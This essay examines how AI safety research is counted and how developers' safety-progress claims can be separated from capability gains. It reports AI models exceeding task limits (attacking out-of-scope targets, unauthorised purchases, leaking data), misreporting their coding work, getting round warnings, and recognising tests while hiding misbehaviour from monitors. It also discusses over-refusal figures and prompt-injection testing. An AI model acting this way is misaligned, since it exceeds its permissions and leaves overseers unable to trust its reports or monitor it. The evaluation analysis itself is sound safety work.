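Buyers may also reward the wrong thing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in base models, so the training that makes a model appealing to use had apparently made its confidence less reliable. An accuracy leaderboard, meanwhile, would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA.

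*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a review of the paper in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that the industry had only moderately reduced such errors three years after ChatGPT, although a huge market awaited whoever solved the problem. This doesn't refute the market argument, because a well-funded problem can still be hard. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, so commercial developers pay for some of this work.

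The market argument is a good reason for funders to leave general accuracy to companies and look instead at rare failures, harm to third parties and how uncertainty is graded.

### A rule for splitting both topics

An overview can sort papers by the property they measure and apply a different test for each property. The table gives the tests for a narrow definition of AI safety research, which counts only work that goes beyond general AI progress.

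| What the paper measures | Effect of general progress | Include it if |
|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution shift | Usually a large improvement | The model beats others with the same ordinary accuracy |
| Corrupted inputs | Fewer errors, but often the same loss from corruption | The loss from corruption shrinks without a large rise in clean error |
| Deliberate attack | Little help, and sometimes harm | Fewer attacks succeed, including new ones, and the model still handles harmless requests |
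| Knowing more | Direct improvement | Leave it out |
| Abstaining when unsure | Limited, and grading often rewards guessing | Wrong answers fall much more than right ones |
| Not asserting what the model represents as false | No clear improvement in models up to early 2025 | Contradictions fall, with evasive answers reported separately |

New attacks matter in the third row because attackers have often broken defences soon after publication. A paper that tests a defence only against the attacks its developers trained on should be included only provisionally, if at all.

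People compiling a count can often apply the tests without running any experiments. Papers on corrupted inputs usually report error on clean inputs as well, so subtracting it from the error on corrupted inputs gives the loss from corruption. If a paper on factuality reports only the share of right answers, it belongs under "knowing more", regardless of its title. A paper that reports right answers, wrong answers and abstentions may qualify under "abstaining" even if it never mentions safety.

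A compiler who wants a broad boundary can add a separate heading for reliability in systems whose mistakes could directly hurt someone. It would include papers that fail the narrow tests but improve such a system, for example by making a tumour classifier more accurate or improving a chatbot's knowledge of drug doses. It would still exclude papers that improve a model's knowledge of film trivia.

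A paper that measures several properties can appear under each heading where it passes, but should count only once in the total. Each entry should give the year of the evidence behind its classification, since a 2021 version of this table would have listed popular misconceptions as a problem that general progress makes worse.

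## Counting the field under narrow and broad boundaries

One count of AI safety research found about 45,000 articles published between 2018 and 2023. Another found 2,328 papers at three major conferences between 2019 and 2026, and a third found about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) working on technical safety in 2025. The disputed work makes up a different share of each total, so moving the boundary may change one figure by an eighth and nearly double another.

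### Tens of thousands of articles

The largest totals come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), whose classifier applies a deliberately broad definition to English-language AI articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. In each report, safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research, and the yearly number of safety articles slightly more than quadrupled over the period it covered.

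ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the window to 2019 to 2024. It lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author and gives their share as 21 per cent, which implies a total of about 56,000 safety articles (55,000 to 58,000 allowing for rounding). For AI as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with a Chinese author, or 25 per cent of the total, which implies about 1.84 million articles. Safety's share of AI articles is now about 3 per cent.

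The change from 2 to 3 per cent is not good evidence of growth, because some of it may be rounding and the underlying data also changed. In the 2018–2023 edition, 30 per cent of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. The newer edition has fewer such articles, even though replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number, since American output was 66 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019. Between the two editions, ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations and expanded its classification of research fields. Comparisons over time are more reliable within a single edition.

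The main source of error is the classifier, which ETO says sometimes produces false positives. Even a low rate of these can greatly inflate the count of a rare topic. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every 100 of 1.8 million articles, it would add about 18,000 to the total, almost a third of the current figure. The count also leaves out non-public research and articles published only in Chinese.

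The broad definition includes a lot of work that a narrow overview would leave out. The prominent research clusters that ETO found in the first edition included algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, data poisoning and the detection of unusual inputs. The ten companies with the most safety articles in the ETO data include IBM, Nvidia and the car-parts maker Robert Bosch, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The field counted this way is rather different from the work of those two companies' safety teams.

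Published totals don't show how many of the 56,000 articles concern preference fine-tuning or robustness. The Almanac now has a separate page for adversarial machine learning, but subtracting its total from the safety total wouldn't work, because ETO can count one article under several subjects. A compiler who wants a narrower figure can start from the labels for individual articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, these labels come from the same classifiers and are available for use with OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work.

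### Papers at three conferences

The compilers of a 2026 classification took every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers and put it in one of four classes:

- AI safety, in the sense of risks from advanced systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
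- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model then assigned each paper in the first class to one of 17 areas and scored how central safety was to it.

| Year | Papers classed as safety | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
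| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |
| All years | 2,328 | 55,794 | 4.2% |

Safety's share is higher in the conference figures than in ETO's data, despite the narrower definition, at least partly because the denominators differ. ETO counts all English-language AI research, roughly a tenth of which has a medical application, while the conference figures cover only papers at three selective venues where work on language models is common. A share of "AI research" therefore means little in an overview without a description of the research counted.

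The rise from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent is a 25-fold increase, but it starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the language model missed another nine that year, the increase would be half as large. Measured from 2020, it is about 12-fold. Safety research at these conferences has clearly grown very fast, but nine papers are too few to support a figure as precise as "25-fold".

Conference papers are also an unrepresentative sample of the field, because a large part of safety research appears in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts. Only nine of the 2,328 papers were about AI control, which tries to keep systems safe even if they are working against their developers, and only five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. The compilers sensibly recommend reading their results as a measure of how far safety has entered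 mainstream AI research.

### Recounting without the disputed areas

Interpretability is the largest area, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Preference fine-tuning falls mostly under alignment training, so a critic of broad boundaries might remove alignment training first, then adversarial robustness.

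| Boundary | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 areas | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without alignment training | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| Without adversarial robustness | 2,030 | 3.6% |
| Without either | 1,573 | 2.8% |

Removing both areas cuts the count by about a third, which is probably too much. Adversarial robustness means withstanding deliberate attacks, and general progress helps less with that than with other kinds of robustness, so many of the 298 papers would pass even a strict test based on their effects. Alignment training also includes methods that make models refuse dangerous requests or stop misleading people. And the language model could already file papers under general capabilities, so some of the work that only makes assistants more useful should have gone there.

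Removing whole areas also leaves disputed papers in the areas that remain. A paper filed under scalable oversight stays in the narrow count even if it does little more than improve a model's answers to science questions.

Someone compiling a count can get a better estimate by judging a random sample of papers. Suppose they read 100 of the 457 alignment training papers and find that 60 measure a reduction in harm beyond what greater capability would explain. The estimate for the whole area is then 274 papers, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 235 to 313. This takes far less work than judging all 457, and the interval is narrow compared with the difference between counting all of them and counting none. The same procedure would work for adversarial robustness.

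The boundary can also be widened. The compilers kept truthfulness, reliability and explainability out of the safety total, while ETO's definition covers explainability and some reliability work. Every 558 papers added from the excluded class would raise safety's share by one percentage point. As an invented example, if that class were as large as the safety class and half its papers passed the tests for factuality and robustness, the total would rise from 2,328 to 3,492 and the share to 6.3 per cent. The compilers have released their classification data and prompts, so a broad overview could use actual counts instead.

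Adding such a class wholesale would introduce errors of its own. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field that includes yearly counts of preprints, originally included a search for truthfulness in its field total but dropped it because the results were mostly ordinary language research on factuality and hallucination. Removing the word "interpretability" from another search cut the results severalfold, since the word is common throughout machine learning.

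### Why size and growth respond differently

Whether a boundary makes the field look faster-growing depends on when the disputed work appeared. Let *d* be the disputed share of all the safety papers in a period. Then

growth without disputed work = growth of the total × (1 − *d*<sub>end</sub>)/(1 − *d*<sub>start</sub>).

Leaving out disputed papers makes the field appear to grow faster if their share of the total fell over the period, and slower if it rose. If their share was the same at the start and end, the growth rate doesn't change, however many papers the compiler removes.

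Adversarial robustness was the largest area at the three conferences from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it. The conferences published 105 safety papers in those years and 2,214 from 2023 to 2026. Excluding robustness makes growth between the two periods look faster if at least 14 of the 105 early papers were about it, which seems very likely because it was the largest area.

Excluding adversarial robustness could make safety research appear to grow much faster. Safety's share of accepted papers rose about sevenfold, from 0.8 per cent in the first period to 5.6 per cent in the second. If 42 of the early safety papers, or 40 per cent, were about robustness, the share without them would have risen about tenfold, from 0.5 to 4.9 per cent. The compiler would have removed only 13 per cent of all the safety papers, but someone comparing the two overviews might conclude that safety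 research had suddenly sped up.

Preference fine-tuning has the opposite effect because it arrived late. *A genealogy of AI safety* searched arXiv, the main server for AI preprints, for a set of safety phrases and counted each matching paper once. It found 351 papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. A separate search for RLHF, reward models and related methods found 25 papers in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The published figures don't give the overlap between the two searches, but they are enough to calculate the extreme cases.

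| Boundary | 2021 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety search as published | 351 | 3,813 | 10.9-fold |
| RLHF papers removed, if the safety search had found them all | 326 | 2,036 | 6.2-fold |
| RLHF papers added, if the safety search had found none | 376 | 5,590 | 14.9-fold |

Two careful compilers could therefore report sixfold and fifteenfold growth over the same four years. Neither extreme is likely to be true, because the safety search probably found some of the RLHF papers but not all of them. The early RLHF figures also undercount work on the method, since papers often describe a technique before its usual name catches on, so some of the apparent growth reflects wider use of the term.

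*A genealogy of AI safety* treats the rise of RLHF as evidence that the method left the safety field and became standard practice in machine learning. On that reading, most of the 1,777 papers in 2025 shouldn't count as growth in safety research. But someone measuring how far ideas from safety research have spread would include them. Anyone compiling an overview should decide what the growth figure is meant to measure before choosing between six and fifteen.

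Safety research also grew much more slowly in ETO's data than in the conference data. ETO reports that safety articles with American authors grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and those with Chinese authors by 365 per cent. At the three conferences, the number of safety papers rose from nine to 370 over the same years. Fairness, explainability and robustness to noise already had large literatures in 2019, while research on the risks of advanced language models had barely begun. A broad definition therefore starts from a much larger base. Differences in venue and country also contribute to the gap.

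### Counting people

Headcounts are the most sensitive to the boundary. Someone can classify a paper by checking its abstract against a rule, but a person may spend one day training a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and the rest of the week making it better at spreadsheets. The largest teams doing disputed work are at companies, which rarely publish how their staff divide their time.

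The best-known recent headcount dates from September 2025. Its compiler estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022, the same person had estimated 300 and 100. The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and then made a self-described intuitive guess for each one.

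For AI companies, the compiler counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability: 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. These 90 FTEs make up about 15 per cent of the technical total. Readers found some of the figures surprisingly small, and one thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The compiler agreed that many other staff might work on safety some of the time, and that counting their hours could raise the companies' totals significantly.

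Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on improving models by optimising their outputs. If none of them were already in the headcount, adding them would raise the technical total from about 600 to 1,100, and the disputed work would be about 45 per cent of the field. In the conference data, alignment training and adversarial robustness together make up only 32 per cent of the papers, but companies have less reason to publish product work than universities do to publish research.

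A single team can noticeably change the total. If a company had 300 people in post-training who spent a third of their time on harmful requests and the rest on general quality, a rule that counts whole teams would add either 0 or 300 FTEs. Counting only the time spent on reducing harm would add 100, more than the headcount's total for all four companies combined.

The broad boundary nearly doubles the size of the field in 2025 but might add little to its growth. One reader guessed that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If the number of disputed staff had grown by 35 per cent a year to reach 500 in 2025, it would have been about 200 in 2022. The broad total would then have risen from about 500 to 1,100, a 2.2-fold increase, while the narrow total doubled.

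The headcount's growth figures have a more serious problem. The compiler drew the yearly graph by assuming that each organisation had always been its 2025 size, so the graph shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower. The fitted curve shows growth of 21 per cent a year, while growth from 300 to 600 in three years works out at 26 per cent a year. The second figure is unreliable too, because the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but weren't on the earlier list.

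*A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $764 million in individual grants to the field, but none specifically for reward modelling, the line of work that became RLHF. Companies pay for most of this work from their own budgets, so including or excluding RLHF would not change the grant total. Counting the companies' preference-training staff could, however, nearly halve an estimate of spending per researcher that divides grants by headcount.

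### Inflated totals and missing academics

Some people worry that broad boundaries make the field look much larger than the effort devoted to its hardest problems. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that extending the term "AI safety" beyond existential risk had drawn both criticism and praise. A funder who reads of 56,000 safety articles may conclude that the field has plenty of researchers, even if few of those articles concern the risk the funder cares about.

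Even narrower collections give some support to this worry. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, gathered some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used the language model Claude to select those it confidently classified as AI safety, leaving close to 4,000. The compiler thinks that most of these aren't substantive and were written mainly to produce publications that other academics would cite. This is one person's impression, and weak safety papers still count as safety research, but it is a good reason not to assume that more papers mean more protection.

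Counts based on organisations make the opposite error. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the 2025 headcount measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many university researchers work on safety without calling themselves safety researchers or belonging to a safety organisation. The academic also noted that Chinese research institutes and American centres for "responsible AI" seemed to be missing. Another reader noticed that the compiler kept revising estimates for past years upwards, and suggested that the true current figure might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

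The compiler largely accepted the first objection. In reply to the second, the compiler said that some of the revision came from changing the assumption about organisations' past sizes, so extrapolating from it probably exaggerates the shortfall. Some entries may also be too high. The non-technical list includes 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to governing transformative AI.

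The conference data give a better idea of how much an organisation-based count can miss. The compilers searched the full text of the safety papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found a connection to at least one of these in five of nine papers in 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers whose text they could retrieve in 2026, or 16 per cent. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but correcting for this raises the 2026 share only to about 17 per cent. A count based on that list would therefore have missed roughly five out of six papers in 2026.

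If each of the other 804 papers took one person-year, they would represent more FTEs than the entire technical headcount for 2025. The real figure could be well above or below that, and some of the authors may belong to university groups that the headcount already includes. Still, counting the missing academics could easily change the total as much as counting the disputed staff at AI companies.

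Earlier compilers ran into the same difficulty. *TAI safety bibliographic database*, an older collection of papers on the safety of transformative AI, gathered its entries mainly by asking safety organisations what they had produced and by following references in review articles. One of its compilers called papers by Hendrycks "very borderline" and on reflection would probably have left them out, because the research would have happened even if nobody had been motivated by transformative AI safety. By that standard, work can stop being counted because mainstream researchers have become interested in it.

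A reader pointed out Google DeepMind papers that Delaney and colleagues had missed in their searches of titles and company websites. The researchers acknowledged the limitation but didn't add the papers, because adding them for only one company would have made the comparison with the others inconsistent. That was the right decision for a comparison, but an overview that aims to be complete would need a new, wider search for every company.

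The evidence that organisation-based counts miss academic work is stronger than the evidence that broad counts consist mainly of capabilities research, but both errors can occur together. Some of the 804 papers without a tracked organisation, and some of the 150 with one, may use safety language for work that mostly improves performance. A compiler could check by drawing a random sample from each group, hiding the affiliations, and applying the same inclusion rule to both. If similar shares pass, there is no good reason to filter by affiliation. If a much smaller share of the papers without a tracked organisation passes, some of the field's apparent growth outside the established organisations comes from labelling performance work as safety research.

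### A template for reporting totals

An overview can make its boundary visible by reporting five things:

1. **Core count:** the work that qualifies under both the narrow and the broad rule.
2. **Disputed count:** the work that qualifies only under the broad rule, listed by kind.
3. **Total:** the sum of the two, with each paper or person counted once, or a range if the overlap is unknown.
4. **Rule:** the test for each group, who or what applied it, and the sources searched.
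5. **Date:** the period covered and the date of the count.

Filled in for the counts above, the template looks like this.

| Count | Core | Disputed | Total | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language articles (ETO) | Not separated | Not separated | About 56,000, worked out from country shares | Classifier trained on a broad topic definition | Articles from 2019–2024 |
| Conference papers | 1,573 | 755 (457 alignment training, 298 adversarial robustness) | 2,328 | Language model reading titles and abstracts, with two whole areas treated as disputed | Papers from 2019 to 2026, without NeurIPS 2026 |
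| Preprints (*A genealogy of AI safety*) | 2,036 to 3,813 | 1,777 on RLHF and related methods | 3,813 to 5,590 | Keyword searches with unknown overlap | Papers from 2025 |
| Technical staff | About 600 FTEs | More than 500 FTEs optimising model outputs | Up to about 1,100 FTEs, or somewhat more | Estimates by organisation, plus Arb Research's estimate for the disputed work | 2025 |

The core figure for conference papers is a low estimate because it excludes every paper in two areas as disputed. Someone compiling the count who has judged a sample from each area can estimate how many papers qualify, move that number into the core, and report the interval for the estimate.

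An overview should also report growth for both the core and the total, using the same counting rule for the first and last years. If the first year has only a handful of papers, the overview should give the number of papers as well as the percentage.

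## Judging claims of safety progress

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested in 2024 rose with general capability, so better scores on them can make safety research look more successful than it has been. If earlier models' scores are available, a reader can check a developer's claim of safety progress by working out how much the safety score improved beyond what the gain in general capability would predict.

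### Subtracting what capability predicts

Suppose that a safety score has closely followed general capability across past models:

expected safety score = 40 + 5 × capability score.

A developer's last model had a capability score of 2 and a safety score of 50, exactly on the line that predicts safety scores from capability scores. Its new model has a capability score of 6 and a safety score of 71, and the developer announces a 21-point gain in safety. The line rises 5 safety points for each capability point, so the 4-point rise in capability predicts a gain of 4 × 5 = 20 points, one less than the developer announced.

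That one-point difference is weak evidence of anything. If past models typically scored three points above or below the line, a new one could easily land one point above it by chance. The slope is also an estimate. If it were 4.5, the predicted rise from the old model would be 18 points, leaving three unexplained, but if it were 5.5, the predicted rise would be 22 and the new model would look slightly worse than expected. If no past model had a capability score above 3, the prediction also assumes that the line stays straight well beyond the data. Even a ten-point difference wouldn't show that safety research caused it, because the developer might have trained the model on similar questions.

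It would be just as wrong to conclude that capability caused the other 20 points. Developers may have done more safety training with each generation, so the line reflects that work too. Suppose that the true relationship is

safety score = 40 + 2 × capability + 3 × safety training,

and that the amounts of capability and safety training, in suitable units, were equal in every past model. Anyone who plots safety against capability alone will find a slope of 5. If the new model follows the same pattern, capability accounts for 8 of the 20 predicted points and safety training for 12. A remainder near zero therefore means that a model is about as safe as other models of its capability usually are, given the usual safety work.

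The 2024 data offer weak evidence of this. TruthfulQA scores rose faster with capability among chat models (slope 38.2), which had been fine-tuned, than among base models (slope 30.8). The comparison is rough because Ren and colleagues analysed the two groups separately. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar subtraction for whole collections of benchmarks, removing whatever the first principal component predicts, but leave it to future work.

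### Better comparisons

Developers can avoid much of this guesswork by testing the same model with and without a safety measure. One example is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on tests of its new flagship model of September 2026. OpenAI gave several models office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so that a careless model might leak data or make an unauthorised purchase. It ran each model with and without a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval.

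| Model | Misaligned outcomes without the policy | Misaligned outcomes with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the earlier model) | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's rate from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, and greater capability can't explain the drop because the model was the same. Astra's rate changed little, from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. The difference between Sol and Astra without the policy is harder to interpret, because the two models differ in capability as well as in safety training. Users get the policy by default, so the fall from 8.0 per cent for Sol to 3.0 per cent for Astra is more relevant to them. The tasks were deliberately difficult, however, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

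Anthropic released one model in two forms, which allows a similar comparison. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields like biology and cybersecurity. If Fable helps with fewer dangerous requests than Mythos, the safeguards are the likely reason.

Researchers who study how to detect unusual inputs commonly follow a norm of holding the model fixed. Ren and colleagues doubt this norm will last, because they expect strong pressure to abandon it wherever a popular benchmark rises with capability. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as root-mean-square calibration error does. That is a good reason to build such benchmarks, but readers of a finished document can still look for a fixed-model comparison.

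Developers can also report the safety tax, which is how much a safety method lowers a model's exam scores, as some researchers do for reasoning models. But exam scores don't show how much a safety method costs to run. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour "with significant compute cost", which adds to the company's expenses without changing the model's score.

Reporting how often a model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), as well as harmful ones, helps to catch a model that just refuses more of everything. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76 per cent of requests that broke its rules, up from 97.27 per cent for Claude Opus 4. Refusals of harmless requests went from 0.05 to 0.08 per cent, well within the margins of error. Harmful responses therefore fell by more than half, with no clear rise in over-refusal. But a more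 capable model may also be better at telling a chemistry student from a poisoner, so we can't tell from these two figures whether the improvement came from safety work or greater capability.

### Questions to ask of a progress claim

A reader can apply the following questions to a survey, a grant report or a system card:

1. How much more capable is the newer model?
2. Does the safety measure rise with capability, and are there enough past results to estimate a trend?
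3. Did anyone test the same model with and without the safety method, and report general capability and over-refusal both times?
4. How did the testers choose their questions?
5. Could the model have recognised the test?
6. Does the author credit a particular cause, and does a comparison support this?

Surveys often credit safety research with improvements without showing that it caused them. A survey that lists falling error rates as an achievement of safety research needs to cite an experiment that links the two. In a grant report, the missing comparison is usually with what would have happened without the grant. If the grantees' model makes 30 per cent fewer false statements than last year's, but commercial models improved by 28 per cent in that time, the grant may have contributed very little.

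### What OpenAI reported about Astra

The table compares some of the safety measures that OpenAI reported for Astra with the most similar measures in earlier audits.

| Measure | Change from Sol to Astra | Most similar earlier measure | Did the earlier measure rise with capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health answers (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5 to 64.7 points | Medical exam questions and MT-Bench | Yes |
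| Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | Substantially fewer | Plain accuracy | Yes |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Significantly better | Jailbreak tests from 2024 | No |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in outside content | 96.23% to 99.79% | AgentDojo | No clear sign: leading models did badly |
| Safe handling of harmful requests, and help with harmless ones | Both better | Refusal and over-refusal | Unclear: the two tended to conflict |
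| Attempts to get round a warning | 64% to 19% of runs | MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy | No |
| Misleading reports about coding work | Sol's rate about four times Astra's | MASK | No |

These matches are only a rough guide. Many of the tests are OpenAI's own, so outsiders can't easily run them on dozens of models to measure the actual correlations.

The health result is the one most likely to reflect general progress. OpenAI describes HealthBench Professional as a test of "model capability and safety". The company adjusts the scores for length because long answers can earn points without being more useful. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. A developer could publish a similar adjustment for capability.

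The choice of questions also favours Astra. OpenAI built several of its tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that jailbreak prompts written to defeat older models will make those models look weak. This can create a large gap between equally safe models. Suppose two models each mishandle 10 per cent of requests, independently of each other. If testers keep only the requests that the older model mishandled, it scores 0 per cent and the newer one scores 90 per cent.

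Results from outside testers suggest a smaller improvement against hidden instructions than OpenAI's own tests do. Failures fell about 18-fold in OpenAI's tests, but those tests use the same automated attack approach that OpenAI used in training. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell about threefold, from 27.0 per cent for Sol to 8.5 per cent for Astra. The two tests measure success differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but both are good evidence of a real improvement.

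Another weakness of testing Astra's behaviour is that the model may recognise the tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation and found 73 cases of serious misalignment for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53 per cent. If the cases are treated as independent, the approximate 95 per cent interval for the fall is 30 to 69 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. If more capable models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, even scores on behavioural tests may start to rise with capability.

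When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the fall was still about 57 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model might recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at one setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

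A perfect score on one test can also be misleading. In an OpenAI test of difficult hacking challenges, Sol attacked a planted target outside its task in 55.4 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI reports in the same document that in simulated hacking challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 where they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute is unsure how far these results apply to real systems.

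### How developers word their claims

OpenAI mostly compares Astra with its predecessor, calling it "better aligned" and "significantly more robust". Its shorter documents also omit some of the qualifications. In the updated system card, a sentence in the summary of the alignment results refers readers to the limits that test awareness places on those results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the same claim without that sentence. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents Astra as the world's smartest and most aligned model, and credits OpenAI's investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. This wording doesn't show how much of the improvement came from safety work. But OpenAI does report, among the main points of both the card and the overview, the unflattering result that Astra's misbehaviour has become harder to monitor.

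Anthropic's summaries emphasize the level of risk more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models", and describes the model as the most capable Sonnet so far. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its reasoning partly on capability: Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk, and Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. These claims are about whether a model is safe enough to release, so they give the reader no safety gain to divide between capability and safety research.

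Older public benchmarks still appear in some releases. Desai and colleagues list which of their benchmarks developers reported in 11 commercial releases between April 2025 and March 2026. They list accuracy on BBQ, the bias test that behaves more like a reasoning test, for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only Opus 4.6 had a second bias benchmark. xAI's Grok 4.1 was the only release listed with tests of sycophancy and dangerous knowledge. More capable models had done worse on both in 2024.

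### Three sources of safetywashing

Ren and colleagues suggest that capability gains are labelled as safety progress through public relations, association with safety researchers, and grant applications. They offer little direct evidence for these explanations, and evidence from other sources is uneven.

Public relations is the best-supported explanation for safetywashing. Ren and colleagues expect companies to report measures that track capability in order to look responsible, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. Companies do report such measures, including BBQ accuracy, but their staff may simply be choosing a familiar test. OpenAI released Astra under heavy scrutiny, after its earlier models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. It published both the boast about alignment and the bad news about monitoring, but one release can't show whether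 scrutiny makes safetywashing more common.

Who did the work clearly affects what some overviews include, such as those whose compilers find entries mainly by asking safety organisations. Ren and colleagues also have some evidence from their own work, since members of their team helped create ETHICS and ImageNet-A, two of the benchmarks that tracked capability most closely. This shows that a benchmark made by safety researchers may not measure something distinct from capability, but it doesn't show that people accepted these benchmarks because of who made them. A better test would give reviewers the same abstracts with and without authors' names and count how many abstracts they classify differently.

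The weakest evidence is for the claim that researchers relabel capabilities work to win safety grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists no grants specifically for reward modelling, so safety grants don't seem to have paid for much of the work on RLHF. A funder could investigate by comparing applications with the papers that followed. If an applicant promised to reduce deception and the paper reports only better exam scores, the safety label was probably wrong, whatever they intended.

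### Safer products and hidden gains

One reply to this complaint is that users are safer whatever the cause, as when Astra ignores an instruction hidden in an email. This is a good answer for users, but it leaves out the risk to other people. OpenAI also classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

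Developers can also reply that reporting a better score isn't the same as claiming a research advance. A hospital choosing a model needs to know whether the model's health answers have improved, and has little reason to care why. Ren and colleagues advise claiming improved safety only where it has outpaced capability. So their advice is too strict for product documentation, but it makes more sense for research papers and for surveys that present developers' scores as achievements of the field.

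A strict boundary can also hide real gains. In the attribution example, a funder might conclude from the one remaining point that safety training had achieved almost nothing. If developers then kept safety training at the old model's level, the new model would score 40 + (2 × 6) + (3 × 2) = 58 instead of about 70.

A funder could misread resistance to hidden instructions in the same way. OpenAI already trains its models against automated attackers. If other developers do the same and give their most capable models the most of this training, resistance will rise with capability. The funder could then measure the training's effect only by comparing the same model with and without it.
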